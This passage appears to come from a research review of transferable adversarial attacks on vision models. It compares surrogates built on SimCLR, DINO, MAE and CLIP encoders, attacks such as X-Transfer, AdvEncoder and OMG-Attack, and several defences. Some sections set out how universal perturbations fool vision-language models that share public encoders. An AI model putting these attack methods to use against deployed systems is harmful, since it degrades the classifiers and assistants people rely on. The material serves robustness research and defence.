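A classifier trained on only 20 images memorises them and is almost useless as a surrogate. Even an auto-encoder that merely copies its input does far better. Labels still helped when the training task used them well. The prototype surrogate even beat a ResNet-50 trained on the targets' own dataset, but only with a large perturbation budget. At a budget of 0.08, the ResNet-50 did better, reducing the targets' accuracy to 39.2%, compared with 43.1% for the prototype surrogate.

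*Adversarial Pixel Restoration as a Pretext Task for Transferable Perturbations* (Malik, Kunhimon and colleagues, 2022) improved the label-free versions by adding adversarial training. Its auto-encoder had to restore images that were adversarially perturbed as well as rotated or shuffled. This lowered average accuracy across seven convolutional targets from 43.3% to 26.9% for rotation and from 43.7% to 24.8% for shuffled tiles.

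Malik and colleagues also tested the opposite direction from CDTA, attacking ImageNet classifiers with surrogates trained on other kinds of pictures. An adversarially trained tile auto-encoder reduced the targets' accuracy to 41.5% when trained on 50,000 comics and to 33.4% when trained on 79,000 paintings. Without adversarial training, the accuracies were 67.7% and 44.1%. Attacks can therefore transfer across domains even when the surrogate is trained without labels or a contrastive loss. Malik and colleagues attribute the improvement from adversarial training to the flatter loss surface it produces. Adversarially trained surrogates also had an advantage in Awad and colleagues' tests.

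### SimCLR as a surrogate

SimSiam's poor results may not hold for SimCLR or MoCo, which, unlike SimSiam, use negative pairs. Few studies directly compare these methods with supervised surrogates. The clearest comparison is a CIFAR-10 experiment by Li, Wang and colleagues, in which attacks on a classifier's output transferred poorly between SimCLR and supervised networks. Two other results in the same paper are more relevant to attacks that use the embedding.

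One experiment measured how much attacks on the contrastive objective, at 4/255, disrupt classification. Accuracy was 78.5% without an attack and 70.3% when the attack maximised SimCLR's full loss, which uses augmentations and the projection head. Removing either of these made almost no difference, but removing both lowered accuracy to 59.8%. When the attack left out the negatives and only maximised the distance between the clean and altered embeddings, accuracy fell to 33.2%. Attacking the classification loss reduced it to 0.8%.

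The paper does not make clear whether the tested classifier used the attacked encoder, so these figures may not measure transfer. They still fit the earlier inference that raising the contrastive loss does not necessarily change many predictions, and they suggest that pulling an embedding towards the nearest negatives is a poor use of the budget. CDTA's objective has no negatives, so it avoids this problem.

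The other result concerns what a SimCLR encoder is sensitive to. Li, Wang and colleagues adjusted random noise until the encoder embedded it close to a real CIFAR-10 image, then trained new networks on the resulting patterns. A new SimCLR encoder with a linear classifier reached 60.0% accuracy, but a supervised network reached only 18.7%, where guessing gives 10%. When they started from unrelated images instead of noise, the accuracies were 41.8% and 22.2%, respectively. A supervised network evidently learns little from the patterns that move a SimCLR embedding, so the shared-features hypothesis predicts weak transfer from SimCLR to supervised targets.

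These results all come from small images, and the transfer tests used neither CDTA's larger budget nor its smoothing. A SimCLR encoder trained with a low-pass filter at its input might do much better, as SimSiam did.

SimCLR encoders are useful to an attacker whose target contains one. Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*, trained 352 classifiers on top of public encoders from 21 families, including SimCLR, SwAV and DINO. Their simplest attack used PGD to turn an image's embedding away from its original direction, without knowing how the owner had adapted the encoder or for what task. It was more effective than strong attacks that query the target, and came close to attacks with full access. However, the surrogate in these tests was the encoder the target was built on, so the success reflects shared weights and is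 little evidence of how a SimCLR encoder would perform against an unrelated model.

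## Larger encoders as surrogates: DINO, masked autoencoders and CLIP

The SimSiam encoder that transferred poorly in the CDTA experiments was a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Larger self-supervised encoders are usually vision transformers, and some learn from hundreds of millions of captioned images, so they may behave differently. Two attacks from 2025 used such encoders as surrogates. The dSVA attack combines DINO with a masked autoencoder (MAE), and X-Transfer combines dozens of CLIP encoders.

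### A generator trained against two encoders

Wu, Tan and colleagues (2025) present dSVA in *Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features*. Like CDA, it uses a generator, which is trained for one pass over ImageNet's 1.28 million training images. Clipping keeps the generator's changes within 10/255.

The loss uses vectors from inside a transformer. At each layer, a transformer computes a query, a key and a value for every patch of the image. It compares a patch's query with the keys of all patches to set how much each of them contributes, then mixes their values in those proportions. An extra vector, the class token, goes through the same steps and collects information about the whole image. dSVA uses DINO's keys and MAE's queries, both from the second-to-last layer. For one encoder, the loss is

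L = cos( S ⊙ F(x), S ⊙ F(G(x)) ),

where G is the generator, F gives the keys or queries of all patches, and ⊙ multiplies each patch's vector by a weight from S. Training lowers L, which turns the features of the altered image away from those of the original. A patch's weight is its share of the class token's attention in the original image, averaged over the layer's parallel attention heads. In DINO these weights tend to be highest on the main object, so the generator should concentrate its changes there. (The weights can matter only if the cosine covers all patches at once, because stretching a single vector doesn't change its direction.)

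With both encoders, the generator minimises λ·L(DINO) + (1 − λ)·L(MAE), with λ = 0.5. Wu, Tan and colleagues expect the two to complement each other. DINO is trained to match different views of an image, which rewards attention to overall shape, while MAE is trained to fill in missing patches, which requires local texture. Earlier comparisons of the two kinds of training support this, but the dSVA experiments illustrate it only with attention maps and feature plots and do not measure shape or texture bias.

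The dSVA paper calls DINO a contrastive method, although DINO has no negative pairs. *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2023) groups it with clustering methods such as SwAV. MAE isn't contrastive either, so dSVA involves no negative pairs.

### Fooling rates with and without labels

Wu, Tan and colleagues altered 1,000 ImageNet images and tested them on 12 ordinary classifiers and six hardened by adversarial training. They also trained the generators of two older attacks against a supervised transformer of the same size. CDA targets a classifier's output, and *Beyond ImageNet Attack* targets its internal features. The table gives fooling rates in per cent at a budget of 10/255.

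| Surrogate and attack | ResNet-50 | Swin-B | Mean, 12 ordinary targets | Mean, 6 hardened targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised transformer, CDA | 74.3 | 62.1 | 75.6 | 61.1 |
| Supervised transformer, *Beyond ImageNet Attack* | 21.8 | 8.9 | 26.1 | 23.0 |
| DINO, dSVA | 57.6 | 33.1 | 65.1 | 63.1 |
| MAE, dSVA | 78.1 | 47.4 | 66.4 | 46.3 |
| DINO and MAE, dSVA | 81.7 | 59.8 | 79.5 | 73.3 |

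These results give little support to the idea that transfer comes from a contrastive-style space. DINO, the encoder closer to contrastive learning, did worse than the supervised transformer with CDA on 11 of the 12 ordinary targets. MAE, which never compares two images, did slightly better than DINO on average. The choice of attack mattered more than the choice of encoder. Switching from *Beyond ImageNet Attack* to CDA on the same supervised transformer raised the average by about 50 points.

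Self-supervised training seems to help when the attack works on internal features. When Wu, Tan and colleagues ran dSVA's loss on the supervised transformer, the attack fooled every target less often than with DINO or MAE. Perhaps a supervised transformer is easier to exploit through its output, and a self-supervised encoder through its features. Running CDA on DINO with a classifier added would help settle this. Rando and colleagues ran a similar experiment with PGD and found that DINO was the better surrogate.

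The advantage of using both encoders may come from shape and texture complementing each other, as the paper argues. It may also come from attacking two different networks at once, which often improves transfer whatever the networks have learned. Training a generator against two supervised transformers, or against DINO and a supervised one, would distinguish these explanations, but the published comparison includes neither test.

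DINO's best results are on hardened targets. Against eight classifiers with stronger defences, with a larger budget of 16/255, DINO alone averaged 19.1%, the two encoders together 18.2%, MAE 13.8% and CDA on the supervised transformer 12.1%. Wu, Tan and colleagues take this as a sign that hardened models depend more on shape. That is plausible, and it would make DINO's features useful against hardened models even if they are not the best choice in general.

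### Which layer and which features

Wu, Tan and colleagues varied the layer, the type of vector and the balance between the two encoders. For both DINO and MAE, transfer tended to improve with depth up to the second-to-last layer, then fell at the last one. They suggest that the last layer is too closely adapted to the encoder's training task. If so, attacking the final embedding, which the training loss shapes most directly, would not make the best use of the encoder.

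A layer's full output, which mixes all the information together, was a worse target than queries or keys. The difference was large for MAE and modest for DINO. The combined attack improved as MAE's share of the loss rose from 10% to 50%, and performed similarly between 50% and 70%.

The attention weights helped both self-supervised encoders on ImageNet and hurt the supervised one, but they were much less reliable on other datasets. In one set of tests on birds, cars and aircraft, with DINO taking a patch every 8 pixels instead of every 16, the weights lowered the fooling rate on all nine targets, and the average fell from 61.9% to 39.3%. An attacker who knew nothing about the target's domain could not tell in advance whether to use them.

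### CLIP's contrastive loss

Unlike DINO and MAE, CLIP has a contrastive loss with negative pairs. It trains an image encoder and a text encoder together on images with captions. In a batch of b pairs, let sᵢₖ be the similarity between the embeddings of image i and caption k. The loss for image i is

−log [ exp(sᵢᵢ / τ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ / τ) ],

and the loss for caption i is the same except that the sum runs over all images. CLIP averages the two over the batch. The formula is SimCLR's with a caption in place of the second augmented copy, and training adjusts the temperature τ as well.

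CLIP's loss compares images only with captions, so two photographs of dogs lie close together because similar captions describe them. The space therefore depends on what people write about pictures as well as on what the pictures look like. CLIP can also classify images without a trained classifier, by choosing the class whose description, such as "a photo of a dog", has the embedding most similar to the image's. This zero-shot classification uses the same similarities that the loss trains, so moving the image's embedding should affect the label more directly than it does with SimCLR, where a separate classifier takes its input from an earlier layer.

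### One perturbation for many CLIP encoders

Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*, looked for a universal perturbation, a single pattern that would work on many images and many CLIP encoders. They minimised the average similarity between the embeddings of clean and altered ImageNet images, within a budget of 12/255. The attack uses only the final embedding, not labels or intermediate layers.

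They computed the pattern on pools of 16, 32 or 64 CLIP encoders, using a quarter of the pool at each step. To choose among them, X-Transfer gives encoder i a score of

Rᵢ + √( 2 ln n / nᵢ ),

where Rᵢ is a running average of how similar its clean and altered embeddings still are, nᵢ is the number of times the method has chosen it, and n is the total number of choices. Encoders score highly if the pattern doesn't yet fool them or if the method has rarely tried them.

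Huang and colleagues tested their attack on nine other CLIP encoders, using eight image datasets, and on four open models that describe images or answer questions about them. They define success as the relative loss of performance, so a fall in accuracy from 80% to 20% counts as 75% success. The table gives success for zero-shot classification and for captions written by two of the open models, LLaVA and BLIP2.

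| Encoders in the pool | Classification, 8 datasets | ImageNet alone | LLaVA captions | BLIP2 captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.4 | 31.2 | 9.4 | 18.9 |
| 16 | 69.2 | 56.0 | 21.0 | 44.8 |
| 32 | 73.6 | 62.8 | 24.2 | 52.9 |
| 64 | 75.6 | 63.4 | 29.6 | 64.1 |

Most of the gain in classification comes from the first 16 encoders. The selection rule adds little, since choosing at random from the pool of 16 gave 66.9%, 2.3 points less than using the rule. The simple embedding loss seems to matter more. When Huang and colleagues replaced it with a specialised loss from an earlier attack on CLIP, the same pool of 16 reached 48.2%, no better than a single encoder.

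A single CLIP encoder was not an unusually good surrogate. An older method, Meta-UAP, computed a universal perturbation on three supervised ImageNet classifiers and achieved 50.8% against the same nine CLIP encoders. The methods differ in other ways too, but perturbations can evidently transfer from supervised networks to contrastive ones. X-Transfer does better only with a large pool, and the comparison includes no equally large pool of supervised classifiers, so we can't tell whether the pool has to be made up of CLIP encoders.

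The effect of the number of encoders is hard to isolate because larger pools also contain encoders more similar to the targets. The pool of 64 adds an encoder very similar to one target, EVA02-E/14, and seven encoders trained on data from the MetaCLIP project, which also supplied the training data for another target. None of the targets is in a pool, but this similarity could explain part of the improvement.

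Huang and colleagues report the same trend when they penalize the perturbation's L2 norm instead of fixing a budget. Success rose from 74.0% with 16 encoders to 89.7% with 64, but they also reduced the weight of the penalty from 0.025 to 0.015, which allows larger changes. They relaxed the penalties on visible patches in the same way, so only the results at 12/255 compare pools under an equal limit.

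Many of the patterns look like buildings covered in garbled text. When Huang and colleagues used CLIP encoders trained on satellite pictures, the patterns looked like satellite pictures, even when computed on other images. The content thus comes from the encoder's training data, which fits the shared-features hypothesis about transfer. But encoders classify the patterns differently from how people see them. One CLIP encoder classified 99% of altered CIFAR-100 images as rays (the fish), and tended to classify altered pictures of food and scenery as cheese.

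The attack affected captions and answers less than classification. With the largest pool, its success rate averaged 38% across the four open models and four datasets, and was only 4% for one combination. *Corrupted but Correct* (2026) offers a possible explanation. Its layer-by-layer analysis shows that the language component sometimes suppresses a disturbance passed on by the image encoder. Small budgets also remain a problem for this kind of attack, according to *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026).

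### A public encoder as a shared weakness

The four open models in these tests use only two image encoders. OpenFlamingo and LLaVA share OpenAI's CLIP encoder, and MiniGPT-4 and BLIP2 share another. Developers who reuse a public encoder need much less data and computing power, but an attacker who finds a weakness in that encoder may have found one in every system built on it. When the attacker uses the same encoder as a surrogate, the surrogate is part of the target, as in Arakelyan and colleagues' tests.

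Zhou and colleagues had demonstrated this in 2023 with an attack called AdvEncoder. Their attacker has the public encoder but doesn't know its training data or the task its users have adapted it to. A generator produces one perturbation for all images, bounded by 10/255. It is trained with a sign-reversed contrastive loss plus a term that rewards changes to the image's fine detail. CDTA instead smoothed its perturbations, but it had to fool networks unrelated to its surrogate.

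Zhou and colleagues tested encoders from 14 training methods, all ResNet-18s, with classifiers for four datasets. For encoders trained on ImageNet, the attack's average success rate ranged from 67% to 83% depending on the method. No type of training was consistently safest. Supervised contrastive encoders were the easiest to attack when trained on CIFAR-10 and the hardest when trained on ImageNet. SimCLR was among the hardest on CIFAR-10 but only average on ImageNet. The attack remained effective after they fine-tuned a whole encoder on the user's data.

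In a 2026 follow-up, *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack*, Lei, Yang and colleagues make the attack targeted by training a generator to give every altered image nearly the same embedding as one guide image. Any classifier on the encoder should then assign the altered image the guide's class. Averaged across ten encoders, the attack worked on 61% to 100% of images, depending on the datasets. After fine-tuning, it still worked on at least 99% of images for five of the six encoders tested, and on 84% for the sixth. Lei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning barely changes the weights of an encoder already trained on a lot of data.

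They also measured transfer between encoders, which is a more direct test of whether contrastive encoders make good surrogates. Images made on SimCLR were classified as the chosen class 81% of the time across eight other encoders, compared with 79% for MoCo v2 and 56% for SwAV, which has no negative pairs. SimCLR's images even succeeded 99.8% of the time against the supervised contrastive encoder, which had learned from labels.

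This is the most favourable result so far for contrastive surrogates, unlike the poor transfer that Li, Wang and colleagues found between SimCLR and supervised networks. But all nine encoders were ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10, and none was trained with the ordinary classification loss. Success rates also varied widely. Adversarial images made with SimCLR succeeded only 20% of the time against an encoder trained with VIbCReg, a method without negative pairs. A test on ordinary classifiers with other architectures would show whether the advantage extends beyond similar encoders.

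Vision-language models are particularly exposed to the risk of a shared encoder because many of them leave it unchanged. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Relational Reasoning in LVLMs* (2026) notes that developers often freeze the image encoder and train only the parts that follow, so the encoder may have no protection. According to *Dithering Defense* (2026), adversarially training the frozen encoder in one such model, PaliGemma, would require retraining the whole model. The FARE method tries to avoid this by keeping the hardened encoder's embeddings close to the original ones. X-Transfer succeeded only 13% of the time against a CLIP encoder hardened this way, but visible patches still succeeded 96% of the time.

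Attack success also depends on the choice of encoder. *Backbone is All You Need* (2026) attacked detectors of AI-generated images built on three frozen encoders. The detectors using DINOv2, a successor to DINO, were the most robust, and no attack on them succeeded more than 62% of the time.

Developers can also combine several encoders, so that an attack on one does not disable the whole system. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (Lei, Yang and Zhang, 2026) tested this on a classifier of animal pictures built on a public DINO encoder. The AdvEncoder attack reduced the classifier's accuracy from 85% to 35%. Adding a BYOL encoder and a locally trained SimCLR encoder, and giving more weight to whichever encoder was most confident, raised accuracy under attack to 59% without adversarial training. Adversarially training the two public encoders raised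 it to 75%. The attacker in these tests did not target the combination. An attacker who knew all three encoders could compute a perturbation against them together, as X-Transfer does with its pool of encoders.

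## A perturbation generator trained against a contrastive loss: OMG-Attack

An attacker can also apply a contrastive loss to a network that wasn't trained contrastively. In *OMG-ATTACK*, Bar Tal, Haviv and Bermano (2023) trained a generator to raise such a loss on the features of an ordinary supervised classifier, while a second network checked whether the altered images still looked like real data. They attribute the attack's transfer largely to this second network, which is meant to keep the images on the data manifold. On digits and traffic signs, OMG-Attack transferred far better than the methods they compared it with, but it was also allowed much larger changes to each pixel.

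### Learning augmentations from an adversary

The generator comes from research on augmentations. Researchers refined augmentations like SimCLR's for photographs over many years, but speech or sensor readings need different ones. *Viewmaker Networks* (Tamkin, Wu and Goodman, 2020) replaced the handmade augmentations with a network that learns to alter its input. The network, called the viewmaker, takes an image and random noise and produces a perturbation to add to the image. Training alternates between the encoder, which learns to lower the contrastive loss, and the viewmaker, which learns to raise it. The noise lets the viewmaker make two different copies of one image, as the loss requires. A fixed limit on the size of the perturbation keeps the viewmaker from erasing the image.

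On CIFAR-10, a linear classifier reached 84.5% accuracy on an encoder trained this way and 86.2% on one trained with SimCLR's augmentations. Random noise of the same size gave 52.0%, so the adversarial training mattered. On speech recordings and wearable sensors, the learned augmentations beat the handmade ones by about 9 and 17 percentage points.

A viewmaker is close to an attack because it is trained to make limited changes that separate the embeddings of a positive pair. But its encoder is trained alongside it to keep those embeddings close. For OMG-Attack, Bar Tal and colleagues froze the network under attack and trained only the generator.

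### The generator and the three contrastive terms

OMG-Attack's generator G takes an image x and random noise η. The method rescales the output to a fixed average size and adds it to the image:

δ = b · G(x, η) / mean|G(x, η)|,  x′ = clip(x + δ).

Here b is the budget, the mean is over all pixel values, and clipping keeps each value between 0 and 1. Before clipping, the mean absolute change always equals b.

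The altered image then goes into a frozen surrogate classifier. Bar Tal and colleagues use the activations of its penultimate layer, just before the class scores, as the embedding. Training the generator therefore requires no labels, although the classifier was trained with them.

For each image, the generator makes two altered copies, x′₁ and x′₂, with different noise. Bar Tal and colleagues apply SimCLR's loss to three positive pairs: the original with each copy, and the two copies with each other. All other images in the batch, original and altered, serve as negatives. They train the generator to increase the sum of the three losses, which moves both copies away from the original and towards other images.

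The third pair is meant to add variety. Without it, the generator could ignore the noise and send both copies to the same distant point. A viewmaker needs variety because its encoder learns by comparing two copies, but an attacker needs only one image that works. It is an open question whether the third term helps the attack or uses up part of the budget. It is also unclear whether the negatives help, since they weakened the attack in Li, Wang and colleagues' experiment on SimCLR.

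OMG-Attack does not train a contrastive encoder. Bar Tal and colleagues motivate the method partly by the way representation learning spreads images apart, but their classifiers had no such training, so Wang and Isola's result about even spread does not apply to them. Good transfer from OMG-Attack would therefore be evidence about the attack's loss, discriminator or budget, not about contrastive embedding spaces.

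### The discriminator as a stand-in for the manifold

The second network is a discriminator, which learns to tell real images from altered ones while the generator learns to fool it. OMG-Attack uses a design called PatchGAN, which scores small overlapping patches and averages the results. If D is the probability that a patch is real, the generator's full loss is

L = α · mean[ log(1 − D(x′)) ] − β · (sum of the three contrastive losses).

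The first term falls as the patches look more real, and the second falls as the embeddings move apart. The weights α and β balance the two terms. After training, the attacker no longer needs the surrogate.

This is a rather weak version of the manifold constraint. A patch discriminator can detect unnatural texture, but it does not check whether distant parts of an image fit together. It also ignores class labels, so it would accept a 5 redrawn as a convincing 6, even though Stutz and colleagues' definition of an on-manifold example excludes such a change.

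Bar Tal and colleagues' formal definition has the same gap. They define a class's manifold as every image that a perfect classifier would assign to that class, and the data manifold as the union of all classes. The redrawn 5 lies in that union, but a photograph of a bird with faint adversarial noise does too, because a perfect classifier would still recognise the bird. Ordinary attacks therefore mostly stay on the manifold as well, so it is hard to see how being on it could explain OMG-Attack's advantage.

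### AdvGAN, the closest predecessor

*Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2018) had already combined a generator with a discriminator. Its method, AdvGAN, minimises the sum of three terms: a classification loss that rewards fooling the surrogate, a discriminator loss, and a penalty on perturbations whose L2 norm exceeds a chosen bound. OMG-Attack replaces the classification loss with the contrastive one and the penalty with the fixed average change, and takes its generator's design from the viewmaker. A later variant of AdvGAN, *AdvGAN++* (2019), also uses the classifier's latent features, but as input to the generator rather than as the target of the perturbation.

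Xiao and colleagues did test the discriminator's contribution. On MNIST, with every pixel change capped at 0.3, AdvGAN succeeded 98.3% of the time, against 91.1% without the discriminator term. They measured both rates on the classifier used to train the generator, so the result is little evidence about transfer to other classifiers.

### Results on digits, traffic signs and birds

Bar Tal and colleagues tested OMG-Attack on MNIST (with a budget of 0.3), German traffic signs in 43 classes (0.015), and photographs of 200 bird species (0.025). The surrogates were small convolutional networks for digits and signs and a ResNet-18 for birds. The five baselines were AdvGAN, the fast gradient sign method, PGD, and two multi-step versions of the fast gradient sign method that smooth the gradient across steps. The table gives success rates in per cent, and the "best baseline" is the strongest of the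 five in each row.

| Target | PGD | AdvGAN | Best baseline | OMG-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The surrogate itself** | | | | |
| Digits, small network | 99.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 99.4 |
| Signs, small network | 33.5 | 20.3 | 33.9 | 67.5 |
| Birds, ResNet-18 | 94.3 | 75.1 | 94.3 | 47.0 |
| **Other architectures** | | | | |
| Digits, first small network | 77.0 | 82.6 | 84.2 | 99.3 |
| Digits, second small network | 60.6 | 72.4 | 90.3 | 99.6 |
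| Digits, ResNet-18 | 70.9 | 72.3 | 73.6 | 89.7 |
| Signs, ResNet-50 | 10.7 | 9.0 | 11.8 | 58.9 |
| Birds, ResNet-50 | 31.1 | 17.6 | 54.2 | 48.3 |
| Birds, WideResNet-50 | 25.1 | 19.9 | 46.0 | 46.8 |
| **Adversarially trained surrogate** | | | | |
| Digits | 6.3 | 8.4 | 8.4 | 99.3 |
| Signs | 16.8 | 7.0 | 17.7 | 64.6 |
| Birds | 12.7 | 4.8 | 25.4 | 38.9 |

Bar Tal and colleagues describe the white-box results as comparable to those of other methods, but this is true only for digits. OMG-Attack was twice as successful as the best baseline on signs and half as successful on birds. They also report that it led by 10 to 40 points on other architectures. Its lead over the best baseline was 9 to 16 points on digits and 47 on signs, but on birds it lost by 6 points on one target and won by less than 1 on the other. Of the three datasets, only birds has full-sized photographs, so the advantage is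 least certain on the kind of image where it would matter most.

OMG-Attack's success rate also varied much less across target networks than PGD's. On birds, it was 47.0% on the surrogate and 48.3% and 46.8% on the two larger networks, whereas PGD's fell from 94.3% to 31.1% and 25.1%. Bar Tal and colleagues take this as evidence that the attack exploits the data rather than a particular model. But a change crude enough to confuse any classifier, such as covering a bird's head, should also work about equally well on all three networks. Testing random perturbations with the same average size and a similar spatial pattern would help distinguish the two explanations, but the published comparison has no such control.

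Another reason the defended networks favour OMG-Attack is that Bar Tal and colleagues trained them on a mixture of clean images and examples made by running the fast gradient sign method on the undefended surrogate. One of the baselines was this same method run on the same surrogate, and it succeeded on only 0.3% of digits. PGD and its relatives make similar perturbations, but the defended networks had no training against the kind OMG-Attack makes. OMG-Attack's 99.3% success rate on digits is still striking, since Xiao and colleagues' own tests of AdvGAN on a hardened network of the same design gave between 12.6% and 18.7%. But it is evidence of a gap in this particular defence, and a network hardened against perturbations with a limited L1 norm would be a fairer test.

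### Classes the generator never encountered

In another experiment, Bar Tal and colleagues trained a surrogate on 80% of the classes in each dataset, trained the generator against it, and used the generator to alter images from all classes. On the held-out classes, OMG-Attack succeeded on 46.5% of digits, 60.6% of signs and 70.1% of birds, compared with 31.7%, 4.1% and 24.4% for AdvGAN. The generator evidently learned changes that do not depend on specific classes, at least for signs and birds. On digits, though, its success rate was far below the 84.3% it reached on familiar classes.

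AdvGAN was the only baseline here. PGD would have been easy to add, since it computes a new perturbation for each image and can use the surrogate's own prediction as the label.

The bird results also suggest that these generators are unstable. On the surrogate it was trained against, OMG-Attack succeeded 67.0% of the time with 80% of the classes and 47.0% with all of them. AdvGAN's success rate rose from 31.1% to 75.1%, which reversed the order of the two methods. The difference in the number of classes might explain part of this, but it is unlikely to explain why the rates moved in opposite directions. Bar Tal and colleagues report a single figure for each test, without a spread over repeated training runs, so differences of a few points between methods on birds mean little.

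### Equal numbers, unequal limits

For each dataset, Bar Tal and colleagues used the same numerical budget for every method. This number caps the change to every pixel for the baselines, an L-infinity limit, but sets the mean absolute change for OMG-Attack, which amounts to an L1 limit.

For an image of four black pixels, each with the value 0, and a budget of 0.3, the largest change the pixel cap allows produces (0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3), four dark greys. The mean change is 0.3, so an L1 attacker may do the same. But the L1 attacker may also produce (1, 0.2, 0, 0), which turns one pixel completely white. In general, the L1 limit permits every change the pixel cap permits, because if no pixel changes by more than b, the mean change cannot exceed b either. It also permits changes in which some pixels change by far more than b.

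If the mean change per pixel is limited to b, an attacker can turn a fraction b of a black image's pixels white. In a 224 by 224 bird image, that is a patch of about 35 by 35 pixels. In a sign image, it is only about 15 of 1,024 pixels, but many signs in the collection are speed limits that differ by a single digit, and a few strong changes in the right place could make a 3 hard to tell from an 8.

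On MNIST the limit barely restricts the attacker. A digit has 784 pixels, so the total change may reach 235. The average MNIST pixel has a brightness of about 0.13, so a typical digit's total brightness is about 102. An attacker could erase the digit and draw a different one of the same brightness with a total change of about 205. A cap of 0.3 on the change to each pixel would instead keep white strokes at 0.7 or above and the black background at 0.3 or below, so the digit would remain legible. Tamkin and colleagues needed their generator to leave images recognisable enough to learn from. They tried mean changes of at most 0.1 per pixel on CIFAR-10 and found 0.05 best.

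Bar Tal and colleagues acknowledge that the different norms may make the comparison unbalanced. As a check, they computed the mean squared intensity for each method and found differences of less than 10%. Their formula seems to apply to the altered image rather than the perturbation alone, which would make it very insensitive to the size of the perturbation. The mean squared brightness of a photograph is typically around 0.25. Turning 2.5% of the pixels from black to white would add only 0.025, or 10%, although the mean square of the perturbation itself would be 40 times as large as under a pixel cap of 0.025. Turning equal numbers of pixels white and black would leave the mean squared brightness unchanged.

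If the formula does refer to the perturbation, the check is much more reassuring, because a mean square that close to the baselines' would require OMG-Attack to spread its changes almost evenly. That is difficult to reconcile with their finding that training failed under an L-infinity limit because the discriminator could always recognise the altered images. They chose the L1 limit so that the generator could concentrate its changes in a few places, and they say the method depends on this freedom.

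Running PGD under the same L1 limit would be a fairer comparison and would show how much of OMG-Attack's lead on signs comes from the limit alone.

### When a changed prediction is correct

Bar Tal and colleagues count an attack as successful if it changes the classifier's prediction, whatever the true label. This makes little difference for signs, since the surrogate classifies more than 99% of clean images correctly. Bird classifiers make more mistakes, and even correcting a wrong prediction counts as a success. All the methods benefit from this rule, though not necessarily equally.

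The rule has a more serious consequence on digits. Bar Tal and colleagues acknowledge that some of their altered digits look visibly different to people and may not be genuine adversarial examples. If the generator turns a 3 into what people read as an 8, a classifier that answers "8" is right, but the attack still counts as a success. The discriminator doesn't prevent this, because an 8 is a realistic digit. This could explain why the success rate stayed above 99% on three of the four other networks, including the hardened one. One could test this by asking people to label the altered digits and counting only those that keep their original label.

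Stutz and colleagues had difficulty finding on-manifold adversarial examples, which is another reason for suspicion. An attack would be a remarkable exception if it changed the prediction for 99% of digits in a single pass while keeping them on the manifold and preserving their true labels.

### Does staying on the manifold cause the transfer?

The most direct test would be to train OMG-Attack without its discriminator and measure transfer at the same budget. The main paper reports no such run, so its experiments cannot separate the effect of the discriminator from those of the contrastive loss, the L1 limit and the new generator.

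AdvGAN's results suggest that a discriminator is not enough, since AdvGAN has one and still transferred worse on signs and birds than PGD, which has none. A defender of the manifold explanation could reply that AdvGAN's pixel cap prevented the realistic changes that OMG-Attack could make. But then OMG-Attack's looser limit is at least part of the reason it transfers well. Yang, Jeong and Yoon (2024) point out in *Prompt-Driven Contrastive Learning for Transferable Adversarial Attacks* that a generator learns from a whole dataset instead of fitting a single image. AdvGAN's results also count against the idea that this makes any generator transfer well, though AdvGAN may be a weak example. *Benchmarking Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (2024) describes a successor, GE-AdvGAN, that changes how the generator's gradients are updated and produces highly transferable examples in much less time.

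The choice of layer is another untested factor. According to *FACL-Attack*, several generator attacks disturb the middle layers of a surrogate because different architectures share more information there. OMG-Attack uses the penultimate layer, which is closer to the surrogate's class outputs.

More recently, Liu, Guo and Gao (2026) tested the manifold idea under a fixed pixel budget in *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds*. They argue that ordinary attacks drift away from the manifold into regions where models' decision boundaries differ, so the perturbation fits only the surrogate. Their method uses an operator to suppress unnatural detail in the altered image before the surrogate processes it. They report better transfer for ten existing attacks on 12 target models.

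This avoids OMG-Attack's problem with unequal limits, but it does not isolate the manifold's effect either. The operator often just resizes the image or reduces the number of brightness levels, which Liu and colleagues call an empirical approximation. Earlier attacks used random resizing, without reference to a manifold, to keep a perturbation from overfitting its surrogate. The method also learns a better starting point for the attack by averaging over slightly different versions of the surrogate, which could improve transfer by itself.

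*Towards Understanding and Boosting Adversarial Transferability from a Distribution Perspective* (2022) argues almost the reverse, proposing that an untargeted attack transfers better when it pushes an image out of its original distribution, because different models then all have difficulty classifying it. For targeted attacks, it proposes moving the image into the distribution of the target class. The targeted proposal is compatible with OMG-Attack, whose discriminator allows an image to leave its own class as long as it resembles some other real image. The untargeted proposal conflicts with OMG-Attack because the discriminator penalises images that fall outside every class. Training the same generator under one pixel budget, with the discriminator's weight α set to a positive value, zero and a negative value, would directly compare keeping images realistic with pushing them out of distribution.

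## Perturbing a latent code and decoding it back to an image

OMG-Attack used a discriminator to keep its images realistic. An attacker can also do this by changing a latent code and decoding it, which limits the search to images the decoder can produce. A strong attack of this kind from 2026 uses an image generator's autoencoder and a supervised surrogate, so it tests whether good transfer needs a contrastive space.

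### On-manifold adversarial examples

Stutz and colleagues used VAE-GANs to search for on-manifold adversarial examples, which are plausible images that a classifier gets wrong even though their true label has not changed. A variational autoencoder (VAE) has an encoder that compresses an image into a short code and a decoder that rebuilds the image from that code. A VAE-GAN adds a discriminator, which pushes the decoder to produce more realistic images. They used a separate VAE-GAN for each class and assumed that anything the decoder for 8s produces is an 8. The attack could change each of a code's ten numbers by up to 0.3. For example, it removed the tail of a handwritten 8 and the collar of a pullover.

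To show that such examples are ordinary errors, they varied the number of training images from 250 to 40,000. More data lowered both the error rate on normal test images and the success rate of on-manifold attacks. These two rates were closely related for letters and less so for clothing, where the VAE-GANs approximated the manifold poorly. The success rate of ordinary pixel attacks hardly changed. Training on on-manifold examples also reduced errors on normal test images, though less so for clothing.

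If on-manifold examples are ordinary errors, they could transfer between classifiers that tend to misclassify the same images. They should also fool more accurate classifiers less often.

### Latent attacks against pixel attacks

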